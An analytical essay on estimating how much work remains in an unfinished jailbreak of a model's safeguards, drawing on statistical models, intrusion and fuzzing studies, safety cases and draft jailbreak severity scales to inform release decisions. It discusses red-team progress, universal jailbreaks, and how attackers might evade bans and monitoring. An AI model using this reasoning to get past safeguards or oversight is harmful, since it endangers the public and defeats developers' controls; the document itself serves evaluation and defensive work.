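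We can derive the interval by assuming that each step's duration follows an exponential distribution with the same unknown rate λ. The elapsed time for the two completed steps and the remaining time for the other two, each multiplied by 2λ, then have chi-squared distributions with 4 degrees of freedom. Dividing the remaining time by the elapsed time cancels λ, and the ratio has an F distribution with 4 and 4 degrees of freedom. Its 5th and 95th percentiles are 0.157 and 6.39. Multiplying these by the 24 hours elapsed gives an interval of 3.8 to 153 hours.

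In this case, a simpler formula also gives the chance of finishing within another t hours: 3x² − 2x³, where x = t/(24 + t) is the additional hours as a share of all the hours. The chance is 16% for another 8 hours and 74% for another 48, and there is a 10% chance that the attack needs more than 96. Because a very long delay is possible, the average remaining time is 48 hours, twice the middle estimate of 24. A report of "expected hours remaining" should therefore specify whether it means the average or the middle estimate.

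The derivation assumes that the 24 hours ended just as the tester completed the second step, but the deadline usually falls partway through the third. A Bayesian calculation gives the same interval in that case, if the tester initially considers every order of magnitude of λ equally plausible. With a constant hazard rate, unsuccessful hours on the third step don't bring its completion any closer, but they count toward the 24 hours used to estimate the rate.

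Most of the uncertainty comes from estimating a rate from only two events. If the tester had completed 10 of 20 equal steps in 24 hours, the middle estimate would still be 24 more hours, but the interval would shrink to between 11 and 51 hours. Testers can make their estimates more precise by recording when they reach smaller milestones, as long as these are separate steps of similar difficulty. AISI's published account of its Fable 5 attack has too little detail for this calculation.

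### Unknown steps and unequal difficulty

Jailbreak testers rarely know how many steps an attack needs. With two steps completed in 24 hours, the estimate changes a lot with the assumed total:

| Total number of steps | Middle estimate of remaining time | 90% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 hours | 0.6 to 83 hours |
| 4 | 24 hours | 4 to 153 hours |
| 6 | 52 hours | 13 to 290 hours |

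Testers tend to discover extra steps while working on an attack, when something that looked like one problem turns out to be two. An early count of the remaining steps is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, though a shortcut can remove several steps at once.

The approach may also be unable to work at all. If the chance of that is more than 5%, the 95th percentile of the remaining time is infinite, so the prediction interval has no upper limit. A tester might still report that the attack will take 4 to 153 hours if it can work, and give the chance that it can't as a separate figure.

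Even when the number of steps is known, the estimate depends on how much their lengths differ. If each of the four steps takes twice as long on average as the one before, the first two took 8 and 16 of the 24 hours already spent, and the remaining two should take 32 and 64, which raises the estimate of the remaining time from 24 hours to 96. If each step takes half as long as the one before, the estimate falls to 6 hours. Later steps are probably harder in most jailbreaks, because testers do the easy parts first and developers concentrate their defenses on the requests that worry them most. AISI's attack on Fable 5, which slowed down on long tasks, fits this pattern.

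### Skill and automation

The calculations also assume that the tester is equally effective throughout. Testers usually learn about a system as they attack it, which speeds up later steps, but they also use their best ideas first, which slows later steps down. Both effects could occur in the same week, and the time spent so far might not show which was stronger.

Automation can suddenly change the rate of progress. AISI has an automated system that turned a weaker jailbreak into a universal one, so an attack may still be close to completion even if human testers have stalled.

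Suppose the tester who has completed two of four steps also has a tool with a 30% chance of finishing the attack in eight hours. If the tool fails, the earlier estimate still applies. Accounting for the tool lowers the middle estimate from 24 hours to 13, but lowers the upper limit of the interval only from 153 to 123. A promising tool makes early success considerably more likely without ruling out a long search. The 30% is the hardest number to obtain, and the best source would be a record of how often the tool had finished earlier partial attacks.

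### Long searches that stay long

If the hazard rate is known and constant, a failed search doesn't change the expected time remaining. An attack that takes 50 hours to find on average still needs another 50 on average after 200 hours without success. This seems wrong to most people because, after 200 hours, they would suspect the attack was harder than they had thought.

The expected remaining effort probably rises as an attack keeps failing, because testers don't know at the start how hard the attack is. Suppose half of all attacks take 5 hours on average and the other half take 500. Before starting, a tester should expect about 253 hours of work. After 24 hours without success, the attack is almost certainly one of the harder ones, since only about 1 in 120 of the easier ones would have lasted that long. The expected remaining time is now about 496 hours. Each attack has a constant hazard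 rate, so the estimate rises only because the failure is evidence of which kind the tester is facing.

If the difficulty of attacks varies over many orders of magnitude, their completion times have a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that extremely long times are fairly common. In a simple version, an attack that is unfinished after T hours has a T/(T + t) chance of still being unfinished after another t hours. The median remaining time then always equals the time already spent, so after 24 failed hours it is another 24. The average remaining time is infinite, so anyone using this model should report the median.

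This formula is the same as the earlier forecast for a tester who considers every constant rate equally plausible, so a team that is very unsure of the hazard rate should already expect a search that has run long to take much longer. The two models differ most for partial attacks. Ten hours without success on the third step are evidence that the step is hard in a heavy-tailed model, but are just bad luck when the rate is known.

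### Evidence from computer intrusions

Researchers began measuring the effort of computer attacks long before jailbreaks existed. In *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*, Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1993) wanted to adapt the mathematics of reliability, which describes how often equipment fails over time. They argued that effort should replace time, because hours when nobody is attacking a system are irrelevant to how well it resists attack. They defined effort to include the attacker's education, skill and experience as well as time and money. They also wanted to find the distribution of the effort a single attacker needs for a breach.

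Their pilot experiment was designed for about 10 to 15 attackers, all final-year computer engineering students with a particular interest in computers. The target was a network of 22 Unix workstations that other people were using at the time. The students had ordinary user accounts, and the researchers planted no extra weaknesses. The study mainly tested whether such experiments were feasible.

*A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) later used data from intrusion experiments to divide an attack into three phases. In the learning phase, attackers are still learning about the system and rarely succeed. In the standard phase, they use established methods, and breaches are much more frequent. In the innovative phase, they have to invent new methods, and the chance of success is low again. A companion paper, *Security intrusion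 process* (1997), attributes any breach in the learning phase to luck.

The times between breaches in the standard phase followed an exponential distribution, as a constant hazard rate would produce. This is the best evidence here for the simple model, but it has limited relevance to jailbreaks. The students' target had many weaknesses, and Jonsson and Olovsson measured the time from one breach to the next, but testers of a well-defended AI model may spend their whole access window looking for a single universal jailbreak. The constant rate also held only while the students used standard methods, and finishing a new jailbreak may require innovation.

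The phase testers had reached when time ran out can help interpret an unfinished test. If they were still learning how the safeguards worked, their failure is weak evidence of how quickly they could have broken the safeguards once they understood them. This may apply to part of AISI's work on Fable 5, because AISI was adapting its methods to long agentic tasks. If testers had already tried all their established methods, an estimate based on their earlier success rate would probably understate the remaining effort.

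Security researchers have also developed time-to-compromise models, which estimate how long an attacker would need to break into a component or system. *The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation* (Zieger, Freiling and Kossakowski, 2018) corrects mathematical shortcomings in the approach and lets attacker skill vary continuously. *Estimating the Time-To-Compromise of Exploiting Industrial Control System Vulnerabilities* (Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt) adapts the approach to industrial equipment and uses it to identify the most critical attacks, so that defenders know where to spend their money.

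These models support including attacker skill in the calculation more strongly than they support any particular distribution of attack times, because their estimates, unlike measured times, depend partly on the models' assumptions. People modeling attacks on conventional software can also use public catalogues of known vulnerabilities. A jailbreak tester would first need a comparable record of attacks on AI safeguards and how long each took.

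### Evidence from software testing

Software testers often have to decide whether to continue a search that has found nothing. In fuzzing, a program runs other software on huge numbers of generated inputs to see which ones cause errors. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) treats fuzzing like an ecological survey, in which researchers estimate how many species live in a forest from the ones they have seen. The parts of the program that an input reaches take the place of species.

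The usual method, the Good-Turing estimator, divides the number of species seen exactly once by the number of observations. In jailbreak testing, a "species" might be a distinct way of getting past one safeguard. If 10 such ways each occurred only once in 500 attempts, the chance that the next attempt reveals a new one is roughly 10/500, or 2%. If every way has occurred many times, the current search will probably find few new ones. Partial results are therefore informative even when none is a full attack.

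*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests using this method to estimate the chance that an attacker finds a vulnerability the assessor missed. The estimate is valid only if the attacker has similar or fewer resources and a fuzzer that is no more efficient. Attackers of a released AI model may not meet this condition, because they often have more time than its testers had.

The method can also go wrong when discoveries depend on each other, as near-duplicate jailbreaks do. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give the example of an imaginary program in which one unusual input reaches about a thousand new parts. The Good-Turing estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, which is too large to be a probability. They propose counting the inputs that reached a part no other input had reached, rather than counting each of those parts, and this gives 0.03. In tests on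 eight real programs, their method's median error was one-fifth that of the older method.

A fuzzer that learns creates an error in the opposite direction. The preliminary study in *STADS* found that the estimators performed well even for AFL, a popular fuzzer that builds on inputs that reached new code. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the standard estimators substantially understate the remaining risk for fuzzers of this kind, because the chance of finding a given error rises over time. Someone who trusted those estimates might stop when reaching an acceptable level of risk would still take orders of magnitude more testing. Human testers also build on what has worked, so underestimating the remaining risk is probably the more dangerous error in jailbreak testing.

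Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, found that each additional vulnerability takes exponentially more effort to find. They analyzed more than four years of computing time from tests of almost 300 programs. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer could find the same known vulnerabilities in half the time, but finding one new vulnerability might require doubling the machines again. They simulated the extra machines by rescaling the recorded times and assumed that coordination added no overhead, so new discoveries would take more effort in practice.

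If every new discovery takes a doubling of total effort, the discovery rate is inversely proportional to the effort already spent, like the hazard rate in the heavy-tailed model. Fuzzing is therefore evidence that the longer a search has run, the more effort the next discovery tends to take, at least when the method remains the same. A human tester can abandon a method that has stopped producing results, which a fuzzer running on its own usually can't do. Böhme and Falk's other result has a parallel in jailbreak testing, where reproducing a known attack takes much less effort than finding a new one.

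Together, the intrusion and fuzzing studies make a constant hazard rate plausible while a team applies methods it already knows, and a falling rate more plausible once those methods run out. For an attack whose last step needs a new idea, the heavy-tailed model is probably safer, although none of these studies measured jailbreaks.

### Forecasting from failed queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Anthropic researchers Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) made forecasts directly from language models' responses. They wanted to predict failures that are too rare to appear in a small test but likely when people send a model huge numbers of queries. They measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the harmful behavior. A query that never elicits the behavior during testing might still elicit it once in 100,000 attempts.

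The highest elicitation probability in a set of queries tends to rise predictably as the set grows. Suppose the best of 100 queries elicits the behavior once in a million attempts, and the best of 1,000 does so once in 10,000. These probabilities are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, the best of 10,000 should work about once in 460 attempts, and the best of 100,000 about once in 60. Jones and colleagues fit this relationship to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

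They tested the method on automatically written requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 90,000 queries, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were that close. The method underestimated the true probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

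Testers can't use the zero-success bound to estimate how much effort remains. After 900 failed queries, they can conclude only that the success rate is probably below 1 in 300, whether the real rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion. Elicitation probabilities can help distinguish these cases. Measuring them takes far fewer queries if the tester can see the probabilities behind the model's outputs, but outsiders often can't. Without that access, the tester has to send the same query hundreds of times. Jones and colleagues did this in a smaller experiment and still got accurate forecasts.

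The forecasts apply when additional queries come from the same source as the ones already tested. Unlike real attackers, the simulated ones did not adapt to the model's responses. The method could therefore help estimate how many retries an unreliable jailbreak needs, but it can't predict when somebody will think of a better one.

Forecasts could also help testers decide how to use their remaining budget. In one experiment, the choice was between a cheap model that could write many attack queries and an expensive one that could write fewer but better ones. The forecasts identified the better option in 63% of cases, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the outcomes differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

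### Who decides when to stop

A preset end date stops testers whether they are stuck or about to succeed, so it biases estimates of the remaining effort less than letting them decide when to quit.

Suppose 100 testers each pursue a different idea. Half of the ideas lead to a jailbreak after 10 hours on average, and the other half after 1,000. If everyone has to stop at 10 hours, about 32 will have succeeded. Dividing the total hours worked by the number of successes gives an estimate of about 25 hours per jailbreak. Now suppose the testers with the slower ideas recognize this and quit after two hours. There are almost as many successes but far fewer hours, so the same calculation gives about 13 hours, and the safeguards look about half as strong.

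The first estimate differs from the true average for all the ideas, which is 505 hours. But someone who assumed a constant hazard rate would correctly predict from it that about a third of testers succeed within 10 hours, whereas they would predict more than half from the second estimate. A preset date keeps the estimate accurate during the test, though not necessarily afterward.

Another bias arises if testers stop just after making progress. With a constant hazard rate λ, the number of steps completed by a fixed date, divided by the hours worked, averages λ. If a tester instead stops on completing the second step, two divided by the hours worked averages 2λ. A team that ends its test on reaching a milestone will therefore tend to overestimate its speed unless it accounts for the stopping rule. The F distribution used earlier does account for it, which is one reason its interval is so wide.

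A deadline can also depend on the results. A developer might give testers extra days because they are close to a full attack, or end the test early because they have found nothing. The government order that cut short 0DIN's test of Fable 5 was much less of a problem for estimation, because it had nothing to do with 0DIN's progress.

Bayesian statisticians are more lenient about stopping, a view known as the stopping rule principle. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, explains that Bayesian conclusions depend only on the data and prior beliefs, so they remain valid whatever rule ended the data collection. This helps only if the record contains everything relevant that influenced the decision to stop. If a tester quits because an idea feels hopeless but records only the hours, later analysts lose that information. A short note on why the tester stopped would help them correct for it.

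### AISI's optstop tool

Pilditch, who works at AISI, developed optstop, free software for deciding during an evaluation when there is enough data. Evaluators often give a model every question a fixed number of times, even after the result is clear. With optstop, they keep sampling where the results are uncertain and stop where the estimates are precise.

optstop repeatedly calculates a credible interval, a range that contains the success rate with a chosen probability, 97% by default. It stops when the interval is narrower than a limit set by the user. A limit of five percentage points, for example, gives an estimate of the rate to within about 2.5 points. optstop can also stop when more data barely narrows the interval. It does this for individual questions and whole groups of them.

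Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, each with about 2,000 planned trials. It would have eliminated between 57% and 97% of the trials and changed the average score by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. These savings depend on the evaluation's design, since one with fewer questions or repetitions has fewer trials to cut.

A success rate near zero needs more care, because a few hundred failures can produce a narrow interval around zero even if the model would occasionally succeed. When the estimated rate is below 1%, optstop treats the interval as five times its actual width. After an unbroken run of failures, the width is roughly inversely proportional to the number of trials, so this adjustment requires about five times as many trials. The nine main tests never triggered the adjustment because their lowest success rate was around 5%, but Pilditch checked it separately.

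These methods would suit a tester who has a finished jailbreak and wants to know how reliably it works across a fixed set of requests. They are less suited to the search for a new jailbreak, because Pilditch's calculations require observations whose order doesn't matter. He warns that choosing items adaptively, or a model that changes during the test, can invalidate the decision to stop, and both are normal in red teaming. A team with only a few days could still use optstop for the routine measurements and use the time it saves to work on the unfinished attack.

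## Weighing an unfinished attack in a release decision

If testing ends with an attack half built, people who want to release the model can say that nobody found a full attack, and people who want to wait can say that skilled testers were well on the way to one. Both arguments rely on assumptions that a short test can't confirm.

### The argument that the safeguards held

The argument for release has four premises:

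- Skilled testers tried to build a full attack.
- They had not succeeded when the test ended.
- If a real attacker could build one, the testers probably would have succeeded.
- Safeguards are good enough for release if no real attacker can build a full attack.

Most of the published hours of testing for Claude Fable 5 went into an older model behind similar safeguards, so it is easy to overstate how many skilled people tried to break the launch version. AISI did attack that version and had already succeeded on single questions, so "they had not succeeded" applies only to long agentic tasks.

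The weakest part of the argument is the inference that attackers will fail because the testers did. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* described a new defense with "no universal jailbreak yet discovered". *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), dates that result to January 2026. In February, AISI published an automated technique that CNAS considers the strongest jailbreaking method up to that point. The January result was accurate, but it covered only the attacks in use at the time. Defenses can also improve enough to resist a new attack. Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak when it tried AISI's technique on safeguards like Fable 5's.

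The last premise requires a standard that no developer claims to meet. Anthropic's more modest standard is that safeguards should withstand several days of attack by top experts, and AISI's test was too short to show that the safeguards met even that.

### The argument that an attacker will finish

The opposing argument also has four premises:

- Skilled testers made rapid progress in a short test.
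- The rest of the attack will take a similar amount of work.
- Real attackers can do what the testers did.
- The developer won't stop them before they finish.

According to CyberScoop, the Trump administration reasoned similarly about Fable 5, concluding that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. But officials were reacting to reports of finished jailbreaks. If a jailbreak had been unfinished, they would also have had to assume that the remaining work was manageable.

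AISI's experience gives mixed support to that assumption, because its attack advanced quickly on single questions and then slowed down on long tasks.

Whether real attackers can match the testers depends on who the attackers are. A foreign intelligence service may have equally skilled people and months to work. A lone criminal also has months but usually lacks the skill, and may know much less about the safeguards than testers at a government institute that has received technical details from the developer.

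The developer can also ban accounts and use the testers' findings to block the approach before anyone else discovers it. Some attackers may not bother to finish because other models are much cheaper to break, as FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Only attackers who need something Fable 5 does better have much reason to persist with it.

It is therefore too strong to say that a determined attacker will finish the attack. But for a cautious official to justify delaying the release, it may be enough that an attacker might well finish it, if the harm would be serious.

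### Updating on partial progress

Bayes' rule shows how much a test result should change an earlier estimate. Suppose a full attack is "easy" if a skilled team would need less than two more weeks on average to finish it, and "hard" otherwise. Before the test, a developer believes there is a 10% chance that the attack is easy. Testers make progress in 80% of easy cases and 20% of hard ones. These numbers are illustrative.

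Out of 100 such models, 10 have an easy attack, and testers make progress on 8 of them. The other 90 have only a hard attack, and testers make progress on 18. If a test shows progress, the model is one of these 26, so the chance that its attack is easy is 8/26, or 31%. If a test shows no progress, the model is one of the remaining 74, 2 of which have an easy attack, so the chance is 2.7%.

Partial progress roughly triples the developer's concern in this example, but the attack is still more likely to be hard than easy because hard cases were much more common to begin with. The progress alone therefore doesn't show that the safeguards are nearly broken.

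The answer changes a lot with the assumptions. This table shows the chance that the attack is easy after testers report progress, if they make progress in 80% of easy cases:

| Chance of an easy attack before the test | Progress in 5% of hard cases | Progress in 20% of hard cases | Progress in 60% of hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 4% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 64% | 31% | 13% |
| 50% | 94% | 80% | 57% |

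How often testers make progress when an attack is hard to complete is probably the most difficult number to find. Estimating it requires a record of attacks that started well and then stalled, which testers rarely publish. The number also depends on what counts as progress. If one forbidden answer is enough, testers will make progress on most models, so a report of progress will be weak evidence that the attack can be completed easily. A method that already works on several unrelated long tasks should be much rarer when the attack is hard.

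The 10% starting estimate is also uncertain. AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by December 2025, so there is little doubt that one usually exists, but that record doesn't show how often one could be found in less than two weeks on a newer, better-defended model. An organization that has tested dozens of models could estimate both numbers from its own records, and publishing them would help others interpret its findings without revealing how any attack works.

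The 80% and 20% also include tests in which the testers finish the attack. Suppose that they finish it in 50% of easy cases and only partly build it in another 30%, while in hard cases they finish it in 2% and partly build it in 18%. A report of an unfinished attack raises the chance that the attack is easy from 10% to only about 16%, because testers would often have finished an easy one. In a very short window, they would seldom finish even an easy attack, so an unfinished one would be much less reassuring.

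Another mistake is to count the same progress twice. AISI first got answers to single questions and then some steps of longer tasks. If a reader treated these as two independent results, each four times as likely if the attack is easy than if it is not, the estimated probability that the attack is easy would rise from 10% to 64%. But the later result extended the same jailbreak, so it should count for less than a separate success by another team using another method.

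### Slow and costly enough to detect

Few people in the field think a developer should have to prove that no jailbreak exists. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Anthropic instead tries to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt, which is a theoretical reason not to demand perfection. A release decision, however, depends on whether finding a successful prompt takes a minute or a year, which the proof does not establish.

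Under this standard, safeguards work if the developer notices and stops most attackers before they finish. The effort an attack requires matters partly because it discourages people from trying, and partly because a longer search gives the developer more chances to catch those who do. Suppose an attacker triggers 200 blocks while developing a jailbreak, and each block independently has a 2% chance of leading to a ban. The attacker then has about a 2% chance (0.98^200) of avoiding a ban. But if the attacker can open a new account in five minutes, even dozens of bans are only a nuisance.

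An unfinished attack is informative under this standard if the tester records how visible it was. In its published summary, AISI reports how long it worked on Fable 5, but not how many of its requests the classifiers blocked or whether an ordinary user would have lost their account. Two days of conspicuous failures would be fairly reassuring, but it would be alarming if AISI had spent that time making progress that mostly went unnoticed, even though the attack was unfinished either way.

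The standard also has to cover what happens after someone develops a universal jailbreak. Developing one may take weeks, but that delay protects the public only until the method spreads, because others can copy it in seconds, unless the model's developer repairs the safeguards quickly. Anthropic promised to move quickly if a universal jailbreak became public. A jailbreak that an attacker keeps private would not trigger that response, so the developer has to catch the attacker through monitoring.

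### An unfinished attack in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Clymer and colleagues wrote an example for a hypothetical AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. Their argument estimates risk from how slow and costly an attack is, so readers can see where an unfinished attack matters.

The developer starts with a set of harmful requests that represent what an attacker would need. Each red team member then tries to get the model to answer them. The results form an evasion-cost curve, which shows how many requests the tester has gotten answered after a given amount of time spent getting past the safeguards.

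Bans would interrupt the testers' work, so the developer doesn't enforce them during this test. It tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds time to their totals. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around a ban, including any identity checks. The developer then combines the curves and extends them beyond the end of the test.

Another curve describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. Some give up after two weeks, while a few continue for months. Experts estimate this distribution, along with the number of attempts per year, the damage a successful attempt would cause, and the chance of success after a given amount of work.

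The model assumes that attackers make the same requests as they would without safeguards, but more slowly. If an attacker can use Q requests per day and needs E(r) days to get past the safeguards for all r requests, they reach the same stage after r/Q + E(r) days instead of r/Q. To calculate risk, the developer averages the chance of success over the time attackers will spend, then multiplies by the number of attempts and the damage from each success. The developer then subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant to find how much the assistant contributes.

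As a hypothetical example, suppose an attacker needs 300 answers and can use 10 a day. Without safeguards, this takes 30 days. If evading them adds 60 days, it takes 90. If 40% of would-be attackers are willing to spend 30 days but only 5% will spend 90, the safeguards reduce the share who get all 300 answers by seven-eighths. Safeguards can therefore be valuable even if everyone who persists eventually gets through.

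Now suppose a test ends after three days, when the tester has fulfilled 30 of the 300 requests. The curve stops there, and the developer has to decide how to extend it:

| Assumption about the rest of the attack | Evasion time for 300 requests | Attacker's total time |
|---|---|---|
| Progress continues at the same rate | 30 days | 60 days |
| The tester would have found a universal jailbreak on the fourth day | About 4 days | About 34 days |
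| The method never works on the other requests | Unlimited with this method | Unlimited with this method |

The data support all three extensions, but these give very different estimates of risk. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that extrapolation is difficult and recommend continuous testing during deployment, giving red-teamers months at a time to search. They recommend a more conservative extrapolation if a developer tests only before release. In this example, the developer would plan for the universal jailbreak on the fourth day unless there is good evidence against it.

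They also simulate what would happen if a universal jailbreak suddenly appeared after release. In their example, risk takes three months to exceed the acceptable threshold, because attackers need time to carry out their plans. The developer has committed to fixing the safeguards or restricting access within one month. On those assumptions, it could release a model despite an unfinished attack, because it would have time to respond even if somebody finished the attack on launch day.

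This reasoning is less convincing for AISI's finding on Fable 5. Clymer and colleagues warn that a month is too slow if a jailbreak lets someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open problem. Some cyberattacks could be that fast. They also assume that attackers are novices with less than $30,000, so the safety case doesn't address governments or organized criminal groups. Its curves count separate requests, whereas AISI was stuck on long tasks in which each step depends on earlier ones. A tester could get 90% of the requests on a list fulfilled and still be unable to complete an operation.

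Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and say the one-month response time is arbitrary. They also warn that very conservative estimates could amount to "crying wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. The model is probably most useful for showing a developer which assumption its decision depends on. The unfinished attack needn't delay release if release is acceptable even with the four-day curve, but the developer needs more testing if release is acceptable only when the method never works on the other requests.

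### Anthropic's draft severity scale

Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in July 2026, when it restored Fable 5 after the government-ordered withdrawal. Anthropic developed the draft with partner companies so that developers and governments could describe jailbreaks in the same terms. Evaluators score a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
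- **Breadth:** how many different targets, tasks or types of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the method.

The total determines an initial level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the finding is CJS-0 whatever its other qualities.

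Evaluators can't lower the initial level, so a developer can't get a high-scoring jailbreak downgraded by arguing that its circumstances are unusual. Evaluators can raise the level if the scores seem to underestimate the danger. Anthropic's examples include a jailbreak that has produced a severe vulnerability in widely used software, one with no quick fix, and one that becomes worse in combination with other unresolved findings.

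Capability gain depends on when the evaluator assesses it. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A model that could find it before other tools did would have given attackers a major advantage, but one that finds it now would score zero because every scanner detects it. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives examples from both ends of the scale, with a public prompt that disables safety behavior across many offensive tasks rated CJS-4 and a harmless database attack copied from common tutorials rated CJS-0.

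By the same logic, Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 would score CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything it unlocked. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and saw a copy of Amazon's findings, gave some outside support for a low score. According to Axios, she thinks the prompts were designed to support defensive work and did not involve mass exploitation of the model.

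### Scoring AISI's attack twice

The draft scale has no axis for how close a jailbreak is to completion. An evaluator could score AISI's attack on Fable 5 as AISI had demonstrated it by launch, or as it would be if AISI made it work reliably on long tasks. The entries below are approximate judgments based on AISI's public summary, not official scores.

| Axis | As demonstrated at launch | As projected if finished |
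|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Unclear, because AISI did not publish a comparison with weaker models | High, if the finished attack unlocked abilities close to Mythos 5's |
| Breadth | Moderate, since it worked on single questions in several areas but only sometimes on steps of long tasks | High |
| Ease of weaponization | Low, because a person would have to complete much of the operation | Higher, though running the jailbreak might still require skill |
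| Discoverability | Zero while AISI keeps it confidential | Zero while AISI keeps it confidential |

The demonstrated attack could score as low as CJS-0 if other models would have given the same help. Otherwise, it would probably score no higher than medium. The projected attack would score much higher, although its discoverability score of zero would probably keep it below critical.

Using only the demonstrated score would understate an attack's expected seriousness because the levels increase steeply. Suppose each level is five times as serious as the one below, an attack is now CJS-1, and there is a 31% chance that somebody will soon turn it into a CJS-3. If CJS-1 has a seriousness of 5, CJS-2 has 25 and CJS-3 has 125. The expected seriousness is 0.31 × 125 + 0.69 × 5, or about 42, which is above CJS-2. Using only the projected score would overstate the seriousness by treating a possibility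 as a fact.

An evaluator should therefore report both scores and the estimated chance of getting from one to the other. Evaluators could also raise the level at their discretion, since Anthropic's list of reasons for doing so is open-ended. But readers couldn't tell from a single raised level how much of the danger is still hypothetical.

The zero for discoverability is also ambiguous, because Anthropic gives it both to a method that takes months of specialist work and to one that a trusted reporter keeps secret. AISI got its first results within hours. If another skilled team could do the same, AISI's silence provides little protection. A separate estimate of how long another team would need to find the method would show whether it is hard to discover or only unpublished.

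### Criticism and rival scales

CNAS published its own proposal four days before Anthropic first outlined its axes. It proposed that the US government judge jailbreaks by how many kinds of request they work on, how dangerous the results are, how many people can obtain the method, and "depth", meaning whether the jailbreak works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long agentic task. Depth suits AISI's finding better than Anthropic's scale does, because AISI had fully reached the single-exchange stage but only partly reached the long agentic stage.

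An unfinished result can easily sound finished. In its account of Fable 5, CNAS says that AISI extended its jailbreak to agentic workflows within days, but leaves out that AISI could not reliably complete long tasks. A depth score would mislead in the same way if evaluators awarded the top level for occasional success.

The cybersecurity newsletter Resilient Cyber calls Anthropic's four axes "a solid foundation" but objects to basing decisions mainly on severity scores. Anthropic modeled its proposal on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber argues that CVSS measures theoretical severity but not whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or what the affected system does. A jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot is much less dangerous than the same jailbreak of a model with access to a company's live systems. The American cybersecurity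 agency CISA has since stopped using CVSS scores to set deadlines for federal agencies to fix flaws.

Software security teams can supplement CVSS with the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Evaluators need a similar estimate of the chance that someone will finish an unfinished jailbreak within a stated period. EPSS uses more than 1,400 features and extensive data on real attacks, but nobody has a comparable record for jailbreaks, so early estimates would have to rely on expert judgment.

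Resilient Cyber also questions whether companies should own the scale for judging their own models. The newsletter's author would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit that is developing a wider scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. He is a founding member of that project and admits to being biased, but the conflict of interest he identifies is real. Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, makes a related complaint from experience in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. He reports that labs listen to outside findings but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee any action.

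Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, proposed its own rating system in November, after the July draft. A common industry standard may reduce disagreement between companies, but the objection that developers are setting the terms on which others judge them still applies.

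### Comparing the decisions

A severity score describes a finding, but the developer still has to choose what to do. Its main options go wrong in different ways:

| Decision | If the attack is easy | If the attack is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Attackers may finish it while the model is in public use | Users get the model on time at little extra risk |
| Release with limits | Less harm, if the limits cover the exposed tasks | Some legitimate users lose useful functions |
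| Extend testing | Testers may finish first, giving the developer time to fix the weakness | Users wait some extra days, and testers have less time for other models |
| Delay until a fix is ready | The developer prevents the harm if the fix works | Users wait longest, perhaps for a fix they didn't need |

Releasing too early is harder to reverse than waiting too long, because a developer can withdraw a model but can't undo a cyberattack. Delay harms people too, since a model that helps attackers exploit flaws can also help defenders repair them.

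As a rough comparison using the earlier numbers, suppose a delay would completely prevent the harm from an easy attack. If there is a 31% chance that the attack is easy, waiting is worthwhile when that harm would be more than about 3.25 times as bad as the delay. If the chance is 2.7%, the harm would have to be more than 37 times as bad. Whether testers made progress should change the decision only when the ratio is between these two thresholds. Below 3.25 the developer should release either way, and above 37 it should wait either way. If the delay would prevent only half of the harm, both thresholds double.

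An extra week of testing can be a good compromise when the decision is close. If there is a 31% chance that the attack is easy, and testers would finish 70% of easy attacks and 5% of hard ones in that week, they have a 25% chance of finishing this one. If they don't finish, the chance that it is easy falls to 12%. Either result is useful, but only if the developer is willing to act on it. If it will launch on Thursday regardless, the main benefit of more testing is an earlier start on a fix.

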